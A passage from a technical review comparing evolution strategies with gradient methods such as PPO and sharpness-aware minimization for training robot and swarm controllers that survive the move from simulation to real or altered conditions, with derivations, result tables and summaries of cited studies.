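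The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the controller's form. Chocolate's parts contain human knowledge about useful ways for a robot to move, so their quality may matter as much as their small number. Its controllers have a simple memory, since a robot's reaction depends on which behaviour is active, while most of the evolved networks react only to their current sensor readings. The search algorithms differ too, though neither uses gradients.

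*AutoMoDe-Arlequin* (Ligot, Hasselmann and Birattari, 2020) removed one of these differences. Its method, Arlequin, works like Chocolate but replaces the six hand-written behaviours with neural networks that EvoStick evolved in advance, without reference to any particular mission. If evolved networks inherently transferred badly, Arlequin should fail on real robots as badly as EvoStick does.

In a doctoral thesis, Hasselmann (2023) reports that Arlequin outperformed ordinary evolution of a single network and crossed the reality gap better. So did a later method, Nata, which chooses from a large collection of evolved networks that behave differently and automatically generates the conditions for switching between them. These results suggest that evolved networks can transfer reasonably well if a method limits how they can be combined for each mission. This weakens the case against evolution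 and supports the view that the form of the controller matters.

The restricted form does not always perform better. In *Show me what you want*, Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) tested three methods on real robots in four missions: EvoStick, Chocolate, and a version of Chocolate that learns from demonstrations. All three performed worse than in simulation. They performed about equally in three missions, and EvoStick fell behind only in the fourth, where the robots had to use cues in the environment to decide where to gather. Chocolate's large advantage in 2021 may therefore depend partly on the missions.

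Simulation alone would probably not settle how methods that evolve networks compare with methods that build controllers from ready-made parts. In *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* (2024), one swarm had to herd another, and a method of each kind did about equally well. All nine scenarios ran only in simulation, where Hasselmann and colleagues had also found the two kinds of method about equal.

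### Newer swarm studies

In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, Kraus and Kuckling (2026) also moved a swarm controller trained with gradients to real robots, using three TurtleBot 4s. They trained one network to distinguish the swarm's behaviour from demonstrations by a person or by a controller trained with PPO. They then used PPO to train the robots' controller to produce behaviour that this network classified as demonstrations.

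Kraus and Kuckling tested the resulting controllers on five simple missions, such as gathering, spreading out and driving at full speed. The behaviours were still recognizable on the real robots, and the scores were broadly similar to those in simulation. The largest differences came from a safety program that the simulator didn't include, which made the real robots turn away from possible collisions. It lowered the scores for gathering and driving at full speed but seems to have improved the score for driving at a set speed.

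These controllers had two hidden layers of 64 units each, making them far larger than EvoStick's networks. Their success is evidence against any simple rule that flexible networks can't transfer. However, the missions were much easier than those of Hasselmann and colleagues, and three robots have fewer chances to get stuck together than 20. Kraus and Kuckling also left foraging out of the real-robot tests, partly because the robots lacked a floor sensor and partly because the controllers were already poor at it in simulation. The study had no evolved controllers for comparison, so it doesn't show that gradient training caused the good transfer.

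A swarm's controller may also have to run on a different type of robot. Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, studied this with two wheeled robots that had equivalent abilities. They found that controllers could potentially be reused on the other robot, but that running the design method again to produce a new controller for that robot gave better results.

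Díez and Aznar (2026) combined the two kinds of training in *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*. They first trained a single robot to navigate by camera, then used evolution strategies to adapt its controller for a swarm. The version trained with the cross-entropy method, which they class as an evolution strategy, visited 36 per cent more regions than the one trained with CMA-ES. They cite Hasselmann and colleagues as confirming that CMA-ES is effective for designing swarms, although CMA-ES barely beat a random walk on the real e-pucks. Díez and Aznar tested their own controllers only in simulation, so it is not known whether the advantage over CMA-ES would hold on real robots.

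## Whether parameter noise in evolution strategies gives robust controllers

OpenAI-ES adds noise to a network's weights during training. This might help its controllers transfer, but only if ES finds networks that tolerate noisy weights and those networks also tolerate a changed environment. The evidence for the first condition is fairly good, but the second is much less certain.

### Why fixed noise favours broad peaks

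The blurred score that Salimans and colleagues maximize is

E[f(θ + σε)]

where f(θ) is the score of a network with weights θ. When σ is small, the score of one disturbed copy is approximately

f(θ + σε) ≈ f(θ) + σ g·ε + (σ²/2) εᵀHε

where g is the slope of the score at θ and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The middle term averages to zero, because ε is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. In the last term, the product of two different entries of ε also averages to zero, while the square of each entry averages to 1. This leaves only the diagonal of H:

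E[f(θ + σε)] ≈ f(θ) + (σ²/2) · tr H

The trace, tr H, is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which is the total curvature of the score over all the weights. At a peak the score curves downward, so the trace is negative, and sharper peaks make it more negative. The blurred score therefore penalizes sharp peaks, and the penalty grows with the square of σ.

Suppose a network has a single weight, and its score has two bell-shaped peaks far apart. One has a height of 10 and a width (standard deviation) of 0.01. The other has a height of 8 and a width of 0.1. For a bell-shaped peak of height h and width w, the blurred score at the top is exactly

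h · w / √(w² + σ²)

With σ = 0.02, the value used for the humanoid, the narrow peak averages 4.47 and the broad one 7.84. ES therefore selects the broad peak, and its finished network scores 8 instead of the 10 possible at the narrow peak. The trace approximation also gives 7.84 for the broad peak, but it gives −10 for the narrow one, because it assumes a small σ and here σ is twice that peak's width.

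The preference depends on the noise size. Below a σ of about 0.0076, the narrow peak has the higher average. At a σ of 0.00224, the mutation size in Such and colleagues' genetic algorithm, the narrow peak averages 9.76.

Small losses also add up in a large network. If 100 weights each had a width of 0.1, the average at the broad peak would fall from 7.84 to about 1.1. To keep a high blurred score, ES has to find a region where most weights barely affect the score or where the peak is much wider than σ. OpenAI-ES follows the blurred score only roughly because its updates use ranks.

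Lehman and colleagues illustrated the drawbacks with artificial landscapes in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. One was a hill with a hole at the top, where the score was zero. With σ at 0.16, ES placed its centre in the hole because most of the disturbed copies landed on the high ground around it, so the finished network was the worst point in the area. In another landscape, the score rose along a path that steadily narrowed. ES with σ at 0.12 stopped partway, while ordinary gradient ascent reached the end.

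OpenAI-ES keeps the size of its parameter noise, σ, fixed, so it can't avoid the penalty for sharp peaks by reducing the noise. Methods such as CMA-ES and xNES adjust their noise during training, so they can settle on a sharp peak by reducing it. The poor transfer of the evolved e-puck swarms is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI-ES, since none of the methods in that study was an evolution strategy with fixed noise.

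### The humanoid experiment

Lehman and colleagues then tested whether ES finds weight-tolerant networks in a realistic task, making the simulated humanoid walk. They compared ES with the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues and with the gradient method TRPO, which varies actions instead of weights. All three trained the same kind of network, with two hidden layers of 256 units and about 167,000 weights.

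A comparison of robustness can be misleading if one method has learned the task better. To limit this problem, the study compared ten networks from each method, all taken when the score was about 6,000. ES reached this score after 100 updates, the GA after 1,000 generations and TRPO after 350 updates.

They measured each network's normal score over 1,000 trials, then made 1,000 copies of the network with random noise added to the weights and ran each copy for 100 trials. The robustness score was the median score of the copies divided by the normal score, so 0.5 means the median copy scored half as much as the original. For all three methods, they used noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same amount as in ES training. They also tested the GA's networks with the GA's own, much smaller mutations.

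The ES networks kept a significantly larger share of their score than the others. TRPO, a gradient method, came second, and it was more robust than the genetic algorithm (GA) even when the GA's networks received only about a ninth as much noise. The advantage is therefore specific to this kind of ES rather than shared by evolutionary methods in general.

The likely reason is that the GA doesn't directly reward a network for performing well when its parameters are disturbed. The best network survives even if nearly all its offspring are poor. Lineages of fragile networks may still die out eventually, but this selection pressure is indirect, and it is weak when mutations are small. Larger mutations would strengthen it, but when Lehman and colleagues tried them, evolution became unstable because too few offspring walked as well as their parents.

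The test suited ES because it used the same kind and amount of noise as ES training. It also didn't account for the size of the weights. Noise of 0.02 changes a weight of 1 by 2 per cent and a weight of 0.1 by 20 per cent, so a network can tolerate the noise better just by having larger weights. Salimans and colleagues shrank the weights slightly during training to keep them from becoming very large compared with the noise. This limits the problem, but the three methods could still have produced weights of different sizes.

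The result may also not hold for other tasks. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) reports a similar test on networks that play Atari games. Adding increasing noise to the convolutional weights, which process the image, revealed no clear trend across games. If anything, two gradient methods, A2C and Impala, were the most robust relative to their normal scores. The paper describes greater robustness in evolutionary methods as plausible beforehand, because they train with disturbed weights. The test left the later layers undisturbed, so it doesn't directly contradict the humanoid result, but it shows that training with weight noise doesn't always produce the network that tolerates such noise best.

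### From disturbed weights to a changed world

Lehman and colleagues speculated that networks that tolerate perturbed weights might also tolerate noise in the environment, but they left this for future research. Whether such networks do depends on how the environment changes.

Some faults are exactly equivalent to a change in the controller's weights. A linear controller computes each motor command by multiplying every sensor reading by a weight and adding the results. If one sensor reads 5 per cent too high, the effect is the same as increasing all of that sensor's weights by 5 per cent. The same is true of the first layer of a neural network. Training with disturbed weights should therefore give some protection against badly calibrated sensors.

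A delay is different. Suppose a robot on a straight track has to reach position 0. At each step it reads its position x and moves by −kx, where k is its only weight. Its next position is

x_next = (1 − k) · x

The robot settles at the target for any k between 0 and 2. At k = 1, the middle of that range, it gets there in one step. If the score is minus the total squared distance from the target, ES will move toward k = 1 for any σ. The robot then tolerates large sensor errors. A reading that is 50 per cent too high acts like a k of 1.5, and the robot still settles.

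Now suppose each reading arrives one step late. Starting at position 1, the robot with k = 1 moves through positions 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and 0, then repeats that cycle forever. A robot with k = 0.5 would settle despite the delay, even though it tolerates smaller disturbances to its weight than the k = 1 robot, because 0.5 is closer to the lower limit of 0. Delays are common on real robots, and variation in timing was one of the most important parts of the randomization that Peng and colleagues used for their robot arm.

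Changing the friction is not equivalent to changing the weights either. If a foot slips, the robot may enter a state it never reached in training, and even a network that tolerates a lot of weight noise may have no useful response.

ES may give little protection against a fault even when the fault is equivalent to a change in the weights, because ES trains against random changes in all directions and the fault lies in one particular direction. Suppose a humanoid's sensor feeds 256 units through weights of about 0.1, and it reads 50 per cent too high. This is equivalent to changing each of those weights by 0.05, which gives a total change of length 0.05 × √256 = 0.8. A random ES disturbance to all 167,000 weights is about ten times as long, but it is spread over so many directions that its component in the direction of the fault is typically only 0.02.

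Suppose also that this fault would cost the robot 3,000 of its 6,000 points, and that the loss grows with the square of the change. The training noise in that direction then costs, on average,

3,000 × (0.02 / 0.8)² ≈ 1.9 points

This is too little to influence training much. The network could have a very high robustness score and still lose half its performance to this one fault.

A broad peak may also be an artefact of the simulator. Weight noise, like PPO's random actions, would probably discourage fragile strategies such as the Khepera's exact ninety-degree turns, but not strategies that need little precision, such as sliding along walls.

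### Flat optima in gradient training

Gradient methods can also look for broad peaks, which researchers in that field call flat optima. One technique is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Applied to a controller's expected return J, it looks for weights that achieve

max over θ of min over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of J(θ + ε)

ES averages over random disturbances, while SAM tries to prepare for the worst disturbance of length up to ρ. It approximates this in four steps at each update:

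1. Compute the gradient at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the return fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Apply the second gradient to the original weights.

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, provide the closest test of whether flatness helps in a changed world. They trained PPO with and without SAM on three simulated running and hopping robots, using the same hyperparameters and no variation in mass or friction. They used five random seeds for each, then changed the mass of the robot's torso or the friction of the floor without any further training. These are the returns before and after the torso became 20 per cent heavier, or the friction 12 per cent lower:

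| Robot | Change | PPO | Share kept | PPO with SAM | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Heavier torso | 4,837 → 3,865 | 80% | 6,562 → 6,210 | 95% |
| Hopper | Heavier torso | 3,215 → 1,556 | 48% | 3,499 → 3,508 | 100% |
| Walker2d | Heavier torso | 4,957 → 782 | 16% | 5,205 → 5,284 | 102% |
| HalfCheetah | Lower friction | 4,723 → 4,774 | 101% | 6,562 → 6,539 | 100% |
| Hopper | Lower friction | 3,075 → 1,580 | 51% | 3,500 → 2,728 | 78% |
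| Walker2d | Lower friction | 4,996 → 4,756 | 95% | 5,073 → 5,134 | 101% |

SAM helped considerably in four of the six cases (both changes to Hopper, and the heavier torso on the other two robots), and did no noticeable harm where plain PPO already coped. It also reduced the performance lost to noise in the motor commands. In a simple navigation task, plain PPO took the shortest route through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while PPO with SAM kept a safer distance. ES got stuck near a narrow corridor in the maze experiment of Such and colleagues, probably for a similar reason. Avoiding narrow gaps is safer when there is another way to the goal, but otherwise it can prevent the controller from getting there.

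These results are evidence that flatness and tolerance of changed dynamics can occur together, but they don't show that flatness causes all of the improvement. SAM also produced higher returns in the unchanged simulator, by more than a third on HalfCheetah, so the two sets of controllers were not equally skilled, unlike those in the humanoid experiment. SAM also uses more computation for the same number of updates, because it computes two gradients for each one.

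Lee and Yoon also measured the curvature in the steepest direction, and the results only partly fit their explanation. SAM reduced it from 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah, but only from 131 to 81 on Hopper. With a heavier torso, SAM helped controllers keep 15 percentage points more of their return on HalfCheetah and 52 more on Hopper. Curvature depends on the scale of the rewards and weights, so the values are hard to compare between robots. Even so, if flatness were the main cause of the robustness, we might expect a bigger benefit where SAM reduced curvature more.

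Methods that don't aim for flatness can also give this kind of robustness. Lee and Yoon also tested RARL, which trains a controller alongside an adversary that disturbs its environment. The RARL controllers kept 92 to 99 per cent of their return with the heavier torso, close to the result with SAM. They did worse than SAM when friction fell, keeping 69 per cent on Hopper and 64 per cent on Walker2d.

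Their mathematical argument covers less than their experiments. It considers a controller whose expected return stays exactly the same for all weight changes up to length E. According to their proposition, its return also stays the same under changes to its actions up to some size Δ, where

Δ ≤ ‖J‖ · E + terms of order E²

J is a matrix that describes how strongly the controller's average action responds to its weights. The inequality sets an upper limit on Δ but no lower limit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the result under two explicit assumptions, that the random variation in the actions has a fixed size and that a suitable change in the weights can produce any small change in the action. For changes in mass and friction, Lee and Yoon offer only an informal argument. They argue that such changes alter the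 rewards, and that a flat peak should make the return less sensitive to changes in the rewards.

The experiment also doesn't test ES directly, because SAM trains against the worst direction of weight change, while ES averages over all directions. That difference could be large in the faulty sensor example. A more direct test would train the same network with ES at several values of σ, choose controllers with matching scores, and measure how much of its score each one keeps under delays and changes in mass or friction. If the weight noise makes controllers robust, those trained with a larger σ should keep more, at least until the noise is too large for ES to learn the task.

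### Fine-tuning language models with ES

Since 2025, researchers have also used ES to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, where the equivalent of a new environment is a task the model was not fine-tuned on. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, rewarded a model for short answers and compared ES with GRPO, a gradient method related to PPO. At similar rewards, ES changed the model's outputs on held-out questions about half as much as GRPO did. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, while ES did not. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the preference for broad peaks but acknowledge that direct evidence is lacking. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, then trained a model on an arithmetic puzzle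 and found that its accuracy at choosing plausible sentence endings fell by about 10 per cent with ES but stayed stable with GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model on four tasks in turn. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell by 3.7 points with ES and rose by 0.8 with GRPO, but its score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. They explain the losses as a random walk, in which noise in the updates makes the weights drift where the training reward is nearly flat. In reply, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, showed that lost abilities sometimes return later in training and that GRPO can cause forgetting too. Increasing the ES population from 30 to 256 changed the average effect on other tasks from a loss of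 5.2 points to a gain of 0.3, and pulling the weights back toward their original values reduced the loss to about 1 point. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that ES largely preserved performance on other tasks even though it moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO, and they attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on a small training set.

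The same drift could in principle harm a robot controller. Suppose a sensor always reads zero in simulation. The weights attached to it then have no effect on the score, but ES keeps changing them at random, while backpropagation gives them a gradient of zero. If the real sensor gives other readings, the drifted weights will affect the motor commands. The robot could then fail because of weights that seemed robust in simulation, where changing them made no difference. Larger populations would slow the drift, and shrinking the weights during training, as Salimans and colleagues did, would limit it. A more direct remedy is to vary that sensor's readings in the simulator, so the score depends on how the controller uses them.

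## Learning under varied conditions with evolution strategies and with PPO

Varying the simulator can help a controller transfer only if the training algorithm can still learn. Jakobi's first gantry networks never became reliable, and he blamed the amount of variation. A varied task is harder to solve, and variation also makes the scores noisy, because a poor controller on an easy floor can outscore a good one on a slippery floor. PPO has a built-in way to reduce this noise, while OpenAI-ES compares raw totals.

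### Skill and luck in a score

Suppose an evolution strategy is comparing two offspring, and one would score 1 point more than the other on average over all conditions. The conditions add luck with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each offspring gets n trials in its own random conditions, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of

√(10²/n + 10²/n) = √(200/n)

With one trial each, the error is about 14 points, and the better offspring scores higher only about 53 per cent of the time. Reducing the error to 0.5 points takes 800 trials per offspring.

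Giving both offspring the same conditions can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to compare them. If luck adds the same number of points to both scores, it cancels in the subtraction, and one trial each is enough. But a slippery floor may lower a fast walker's score by 20 points and a slow one's by only 5, so luck may not cancel completely. If the two scores have a correlation of ρ, each offspring needs 800(1 − ρ) trials, which is 80 when ρ is 0.9. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which compares learning algorithms in a simulated economy, likewise reports that sharing random seeds makes comparisons more precise when the outcomes are positively correlated and has no advantage when the correlation is zero.

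The correlation can be low. Ba and colleagues measured it for language models solving school math problems. The scores of a disturbed model and the undisturbed one had a correlation of 0.28 with the same random seed and 0.06 with independent seeds. In the example above, a correlation of 0.28 would still mean nearly 580 trials per offspring. A likely reason for the low correlation is that once the two models write a different word, the same random numbers lead to different texts. Two simulated robots could diverge in the same way after one stumbles.

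OpenAI-ES can learn from comparisons that are almost uninformative on their own, because it pools many pairs of offspring in every update and random errors partly cancel over many updates. But more noise slows learning, and enough noise may stop it entirely. Ranking the scores doesn't prevent this, because an offspring that scores well by luck still ranks too high.

PPO handles luck differently. Suppose half the trials have a dry floor, where the current controller averages 60 points, and half have a wet floor, where it averages 40. This alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 10. Now suppose a certain action gains one extra point on either floor. The total is then 61 on a dry floor and 41 on a wet one, and 41 looks bad next to an ordinary dry-floor score of 60. PPO instead subtracts the score that its value function predicts for that state, so the advantage is

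61 − 60 = 1 on the dry floor, and 41 − 40 = 1 on the wet floor.

Subtracting the prediction removes much of the noise, and it leaves the average direction of the update unchanged because the prediction doesn't depend on the action. PPO also makes a new prediction at every step, so it doesn't penalize an action for bad luck earlier in the trial.

This works only if the value function's inputs distinguish the conditions. If they don't reveal that the floor is wet, the value function predicts 50 in both cases, the advantages are 11 and −9, and all the noise remains. Milano and Nolfi suggest giving the value function extra information that is available in the simulator but not on the real robot. The finished controller doesn't need this information, because PPO uses the value function only during training.

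### Ten runs of simulated volleyball

Milano and Nolfi compared the two algorithms on Slime Volley, a simulated volleyball game with one player on each side of a net. The player on the left had to learn to beat the player on the right, which used a fixed, pre-trained controller. The game launched the ball at a random angle and speed. A beginner could rarely reach the ball, so its score at first depended mainly on how often the ball came toward its side.

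Each algorithm ran ten times, for ten million time steps per run. OpenAI-ES used a population of 40 and scored each offspring on a single episode. PPO quickly learned to play well, while OpenAI-ES failed.

Milano and Nolfi then balanced the launches by following each random launch with one at the same speed in the opposite direction, so both players received the ball equally often and from the same relative angles. The range of launches stayed the same, but the player's score depended much less on luck, and OpenAI-ES now learned the game. This is good evidence that noisy scores had held it back, rather than the variety of launches itself.

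They also changed the balanced game so that both offspring in each mirrored pair, θ + σε and θ − σε, faced the same conditions. This version performed significantly better than standard OpenAI-ES. Since the test used the balanced game, it doesn't show whether shared conditions alone would have been enough to learn the original game.

Researchers also use this technique outside robotics. *Evolutionary One-Step Generators* (2026) evolves networks that design molecules. It gives both members of a pair the same random inputs, because independent noise can make even identical networks produce different results. Mirrored pairs can also help without shared conditions. In *Enhancing Performance of Evolutionary Strategies with Symmetric Sampling (Furthermore, Weight Decay)*, Pagliuca (2026) added them to CMA-ES, xNES and sNES (a simpler relative of xNES). Average scores rose for all three algorithms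 on all four robot tasks, though not always significantly.

Another remedy is to control how difficult the conditions are. An earlier method by Milano and Nolfi, described in *Automated curriculum learning for embodied agents a neuroevolutionary approach*, estimates the difficulty of each condition from how badly recent controllers did in it, then chooses conditions of suitable difficulty for the next generations.

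OpenAI-ES may have failed on the original game partly because of its settings, since one episode per offspring and a population of 40 leave a lot of noise. PPO also had a larger network, with 256 hidden units compared with 64. *A Tutorial on Training Self-Play Agents* describes training CMA-ES on Slime Volley for a few thousand generations. The resulting player beat the built-in opponent by an average of 1.15 points out of a possible 5, compared with 1.38 for a PPO player. CMA-ES is a different algorithm from OpenAI-ES, but its success shows that an evolution strategy can learn the game despite the random launches.

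Milano and Nolfi measured how well each algorithm learned the game it trained on. They didn't test the finished players under conditions outside the training range, so PPO's success doesn't show that its controllers would transfer better. The tutorial gives a small illustration of how the two can differ. It matched the same PPO and CMA-ES players against three opponents that neither had met in training. Two of these had learned by playing against other versions of themselves, and the third by cooperating with a copy of itself to keep the ball in play:

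| Opponent | PPO player | CMA-ES player |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent, used in training | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| Evolved by a GA through self-play | −3.13 | −0.30 |
| Trained with PPO through self-play | −0.12 | 2.30 |
| Evolved by CMA-ES through cooperation | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The PPO player did better against the opponent it had trained with, but much worse against two of the three new ones. The comparison used only one player per method, so another training run might have reversed the result.

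### Noise in the actions

PPO varies its actions randomly, a lot at first and usually less as training goes on, while OpenAI-ES leaves the actions undisturbed unless researchers add noise to them. Milano and Nolfi argue that PPO's random variation rules out some simple strategies, because they work only if the controller can act precisely.

In the Atari games Centipede and Breakout, OpenAI-ES moved the player to one spot and kept it there. PPO's random actions made this impossible, so it had to learn to play from many positions. Staying in one spot worked very well in Centipede, where OpenAI-ES scored about 26,000 against PPO's 4,200. In Breakout, OpenAI-ES got stuck with this strategy and scored 30 against PPO's 350. Over 21 games, PPO did significantly better in eight and OpenAI-ES in six.

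This difference could affect transfer, because action noise discourages brittle strategies like the Khepera's exact ninety-degree turns. The noise doesn't rule out simple strategies that need little precision, like waiting at the goal in the guppy experiment. Milano and Nolfi didn't test whether the simple Atari strategies would fail in altered games.

Adding noise to the actions in OpenAI-ES might give the same protection, and Milano and Nolfi tried this on three simulated walking and hopping robots. Small noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, significantly improved performance on Hopper and Humanoid and made no significant difference on Walker2d. PPO-style noise, which started with a standard deviation near 1, made performance significantly worse on all three.

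PPO probably tolerates large noise better because it can credit a good result to the random action that led to it. OpenAI-ES receives only the total score, so random actions just make that score noisier.

Strong noise also makes walking harder to learn. Milano and Nolfi use this to explain why PPO needed a bonus for staying upright on Hopper and Walker2d. Without the bonus, robots trained with PPO fell over after a few steps. Robots trained with OpenAI-ES learned to walk without the bonus, but when given the bonus, they learned to stand still and collect it.

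### How much variation OpenAI-ES can tolerate

OpenAI-ES can cope with more variation than the volleyball result suggests. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, measured how much luck it faced on five simulated walking and hopping tasks. They scored the whole population twice in each generation, under independent random conditions, and compared each offspring's two ranks. The impact of variation is

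impact = average change in rank / (population size − 1)

If the scores reflected only luck, the impact would be about 0.333. The signal is therefore defined as (0.333 − impact) / 0.333, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

In the first experiment, each robot started with its joint angles randomly changed by around 0.1 radians (6 degrees). The signal was 25 per cent on Hopper, the highest of the five tasks, and only 3 per cent on Humanoid. Even on Hopper, an offspring typically moved about ten places in the ranking of a population of 40 between its two evaluations. OpenAI-ES still learned effective movement on every task except Humanoid. When Carvalho and Nolfi reduced the changes to about 0.03 radians, it also learned Humanoid in most runs.

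These runs used rewards designed for evolution. With rewards designed for reinforcement learning, which included the bonus for staying upright, most of the robots learned to stand still.

Evaluating each offspring over more episodes should make its score more accurate, so Carvalho and Nolfi also tried 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 episodes per offspring, and increased the total number of training steps in proportion. The extra episodes improved performance on Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, made no significant difference on HalfCheetah, and reduced performance on Walker2d. Carvalho and Nolfi suggest that averaging over many episodes can favour mediocre strategies that rarely fail over better ones that sometimes do. Noise in the scores can also help evolution explore, because a worse network may survive and later lead to a better one.

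Noise in the actions caused less trouble than variation in the starting posture. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, the best overall results came from a constant noise level of 0.3, thirty times the usual 0.01. With the reinforcement-learning rewards, robots trained at 0.3 did better than those trained at 0.01 even in tests at 0.01, partly because the larger noise made them less likely to get stuck standing still. Increasing the noise gradually, within an episode or over generations, was no better than keeping it constant.

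Carvalho and Nolfi's explanation is that a robot can correct small disturbances as they happen, whereas a bad starting posture can decide the trial before the robot can respond. Together with Milano and Nolfi's result for PPO-sized noise, this suggests that OpenAI-ES benefits from moderate action noise but tolerates less noise than PPO.

### Changing the conditions between generations

One way to compare candidates fairly while keeping variation is to test every candidate in a generation under the same conditions and change those conditions later. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, tested how often to change them. The network had to balance two poles on a cart, on a surface whose slope and friction varied between trials. It received both values as inputs.

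Milano and colleagues compared conditions that stayed fixed throughout evolution with conditions that changed every generation or every 100 generations. They ran each version 30 times and tested the evolved controllers on 1,000 random combinations of slope, friction and starting state. Fixed conditions gave the worst results, even with 200 trials per candidate, the number that worked best for them. Both kinds of changing conditions did better with only 25 trials, and changing every 100 generations worked best. In a further comparison, intervals from 10 to 200 generations worked about equally well. They suggest that conditions have to last long enough for useful mutations to spread, but not so long that the population specializes in them.

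*Robust optimization through neuroevolution* (Pagliuca and Nolfi, 2019) extended this to five evolutionary algorithms, with 40 runs of each. The experiments used a cart with two poles on a flat surface and varied only the starting positions and speeds. Each candidate had 20 trials, with the same 20 starting states for every candidate in a generation. The table gives the average fraction of the time that the best controllers stayed within the allowed limits when started from 500 new states. "Steady-state" is a simple algorithm in which each parent produces one mutated copy and the better half of all parents and copies survives.

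| Algorithm | Same 20 states throughout | New states every 25 generations | New states every generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xNES | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.567 |
| CMA-ES | 0.364 | 0.571 | 0.455 |
| sNES | 0.325 | 0.384 | 0.483 |
| Steady-state | 0.043 | 0.332 | 0.151 |
| NEAT | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.166 |

Changing the starting states during training helped every algorithm except NEAT. Each row compares runs of the same algorithm, so this is clear evidence that variation in training can improve generalization. But the benefit and the best rate for changing the starting states both depended heavily on the algorithm.

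The number of trials per candidate also affected the score. With new states every generation, xNES scored 0.087 with one trial per candidate, 0.508 with 10, 0.607 with 100 and 0.517 with 1,000. The total number of trials was fixed, so more trials per candidate left fewer generations in which to improve.

The 500 test states came from the same ranges as the training states, so the experiment shows generalization only to new states within those ranges. Pagliuca and Nolfi think CMA-ES, xNES and sNES may have done well partly because they tend to select networks that tolerate changes in their weights. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because these algorithms also differ from the others in how they search.

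### Training on many bodies

Varying the robot's body is a harder test, because the same command can produce a very different movement when the legs are longer. In *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, Triebold and Yaman (2023) used xNES to evolve controllers for three simulated walking robots and a cart that balances a pole. They varied the dimensions of the robots' legs and the length and mass of the pole. They trained on 1, 16, 25, 49 or 64 different bodies, with 30 runs for each number, and gave the network no direct information about which body it was controlling.

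Each generation of their method has three steps:

1. Score all candidates on one body and update the search.
2. Test the best candidate on every training body, and save it if its average is the highest so far.
3. Move to another body for the next generation.

If progress stalls, the method sets aside the bodies on which the saved controller does much worse than its average. Later it evolves a separate controller for them from scratch.

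Controllers trained on more bodies worked on more bodies. For the pole, a controller trained on one body handled 37 per cent of the test variations adequately, and one trained on 64 handled 69 per cent. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the number of bodies handled adequately rose from 14 to 112. At least 48 of those 112 must have been new to the controller, since it had trained on only 64.

Training on more bodies lowered scores on the standard body. Ant's median score fell from 1,482 after training on that body alone to 562 after training on 64, and the average for the two-legged Walker2D fell from 2,420 to 843. Walker2D also benefited less from the varied training, as its controllers never handled as many as 30 of the test bodies well. Part of the drop in scores may come from limited training time, because generations spent on other bodies left fewer for the standard one.

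The results for the walking robots also don't always come from a single generalist controller. With 64 training bodies, the method produced an average of 2.3 controllers for Ant, 2.5 for Bipedal Walker and 3.1 for Walker2D. Using them on an unfamiliar body would require some way of choosing among them. Pole balancing was the only task that always needed just one controller.

Triebold and Yaman also compared four training schedules, using 64 bodies for the pole task and Bipedal Walker. One moved through the bodies in order, changing one dimension in small steps. Another picked bodies at random. The last two took random walks through the range of bodies, with small or large steps. The ordered schedule generalized best, and the random walk with large steps generalized worst. By contrast, Carvalho and Nolfi found no advantage in gradually increasing action noise, but an ordered sequence of bodies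 does not necessarily get harder. The ordered schedule may help because it keeps each change small enough for the current controller to adapt.

Testing one body per generation also worked better than testing every candidate on all 64. For Bipedal Walker, with a population of 23, the one-body method needed 23 + 64 = 87 trials per generation, while full testing needed 23 × 64 = 1,472. The one-body method performed significantly better after about 170,000 trials than full testing did after about 290,000. As in the pole-balancing experiments, many generations of rough but fair comparisons worked better than fewer generations of very accurate ones.

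In all these tests, the legs changed size together. Damage to a real robot often affects only one leg, and Triebold and Yaman did not test their controllers in that case.

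## Direct comparisons in changed tasks, terrains and bodies

Few experiments test evolved and gradient-trained controllers under the same change in task, terrain or body. One obstacle is that each algorithm may need its own reward. *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) trains its controllers with evolution strategies and excludes PPO for this reason. Milano and Nolfi compared the two kinds of algorithm closely, but only under the training conditions.

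The existing experiments differ in what happens after the task, terrain or body changes. If training continues, they measure how well an algorithm keeps learning. If training has ended, they measure how well the finished controller performs, which is closer to zero-shot transfer. Some experiments also end training before the change, but then test many finished controllers from each method in the new conditions and keep the best one for each.

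### Weakened legs and altered gravity

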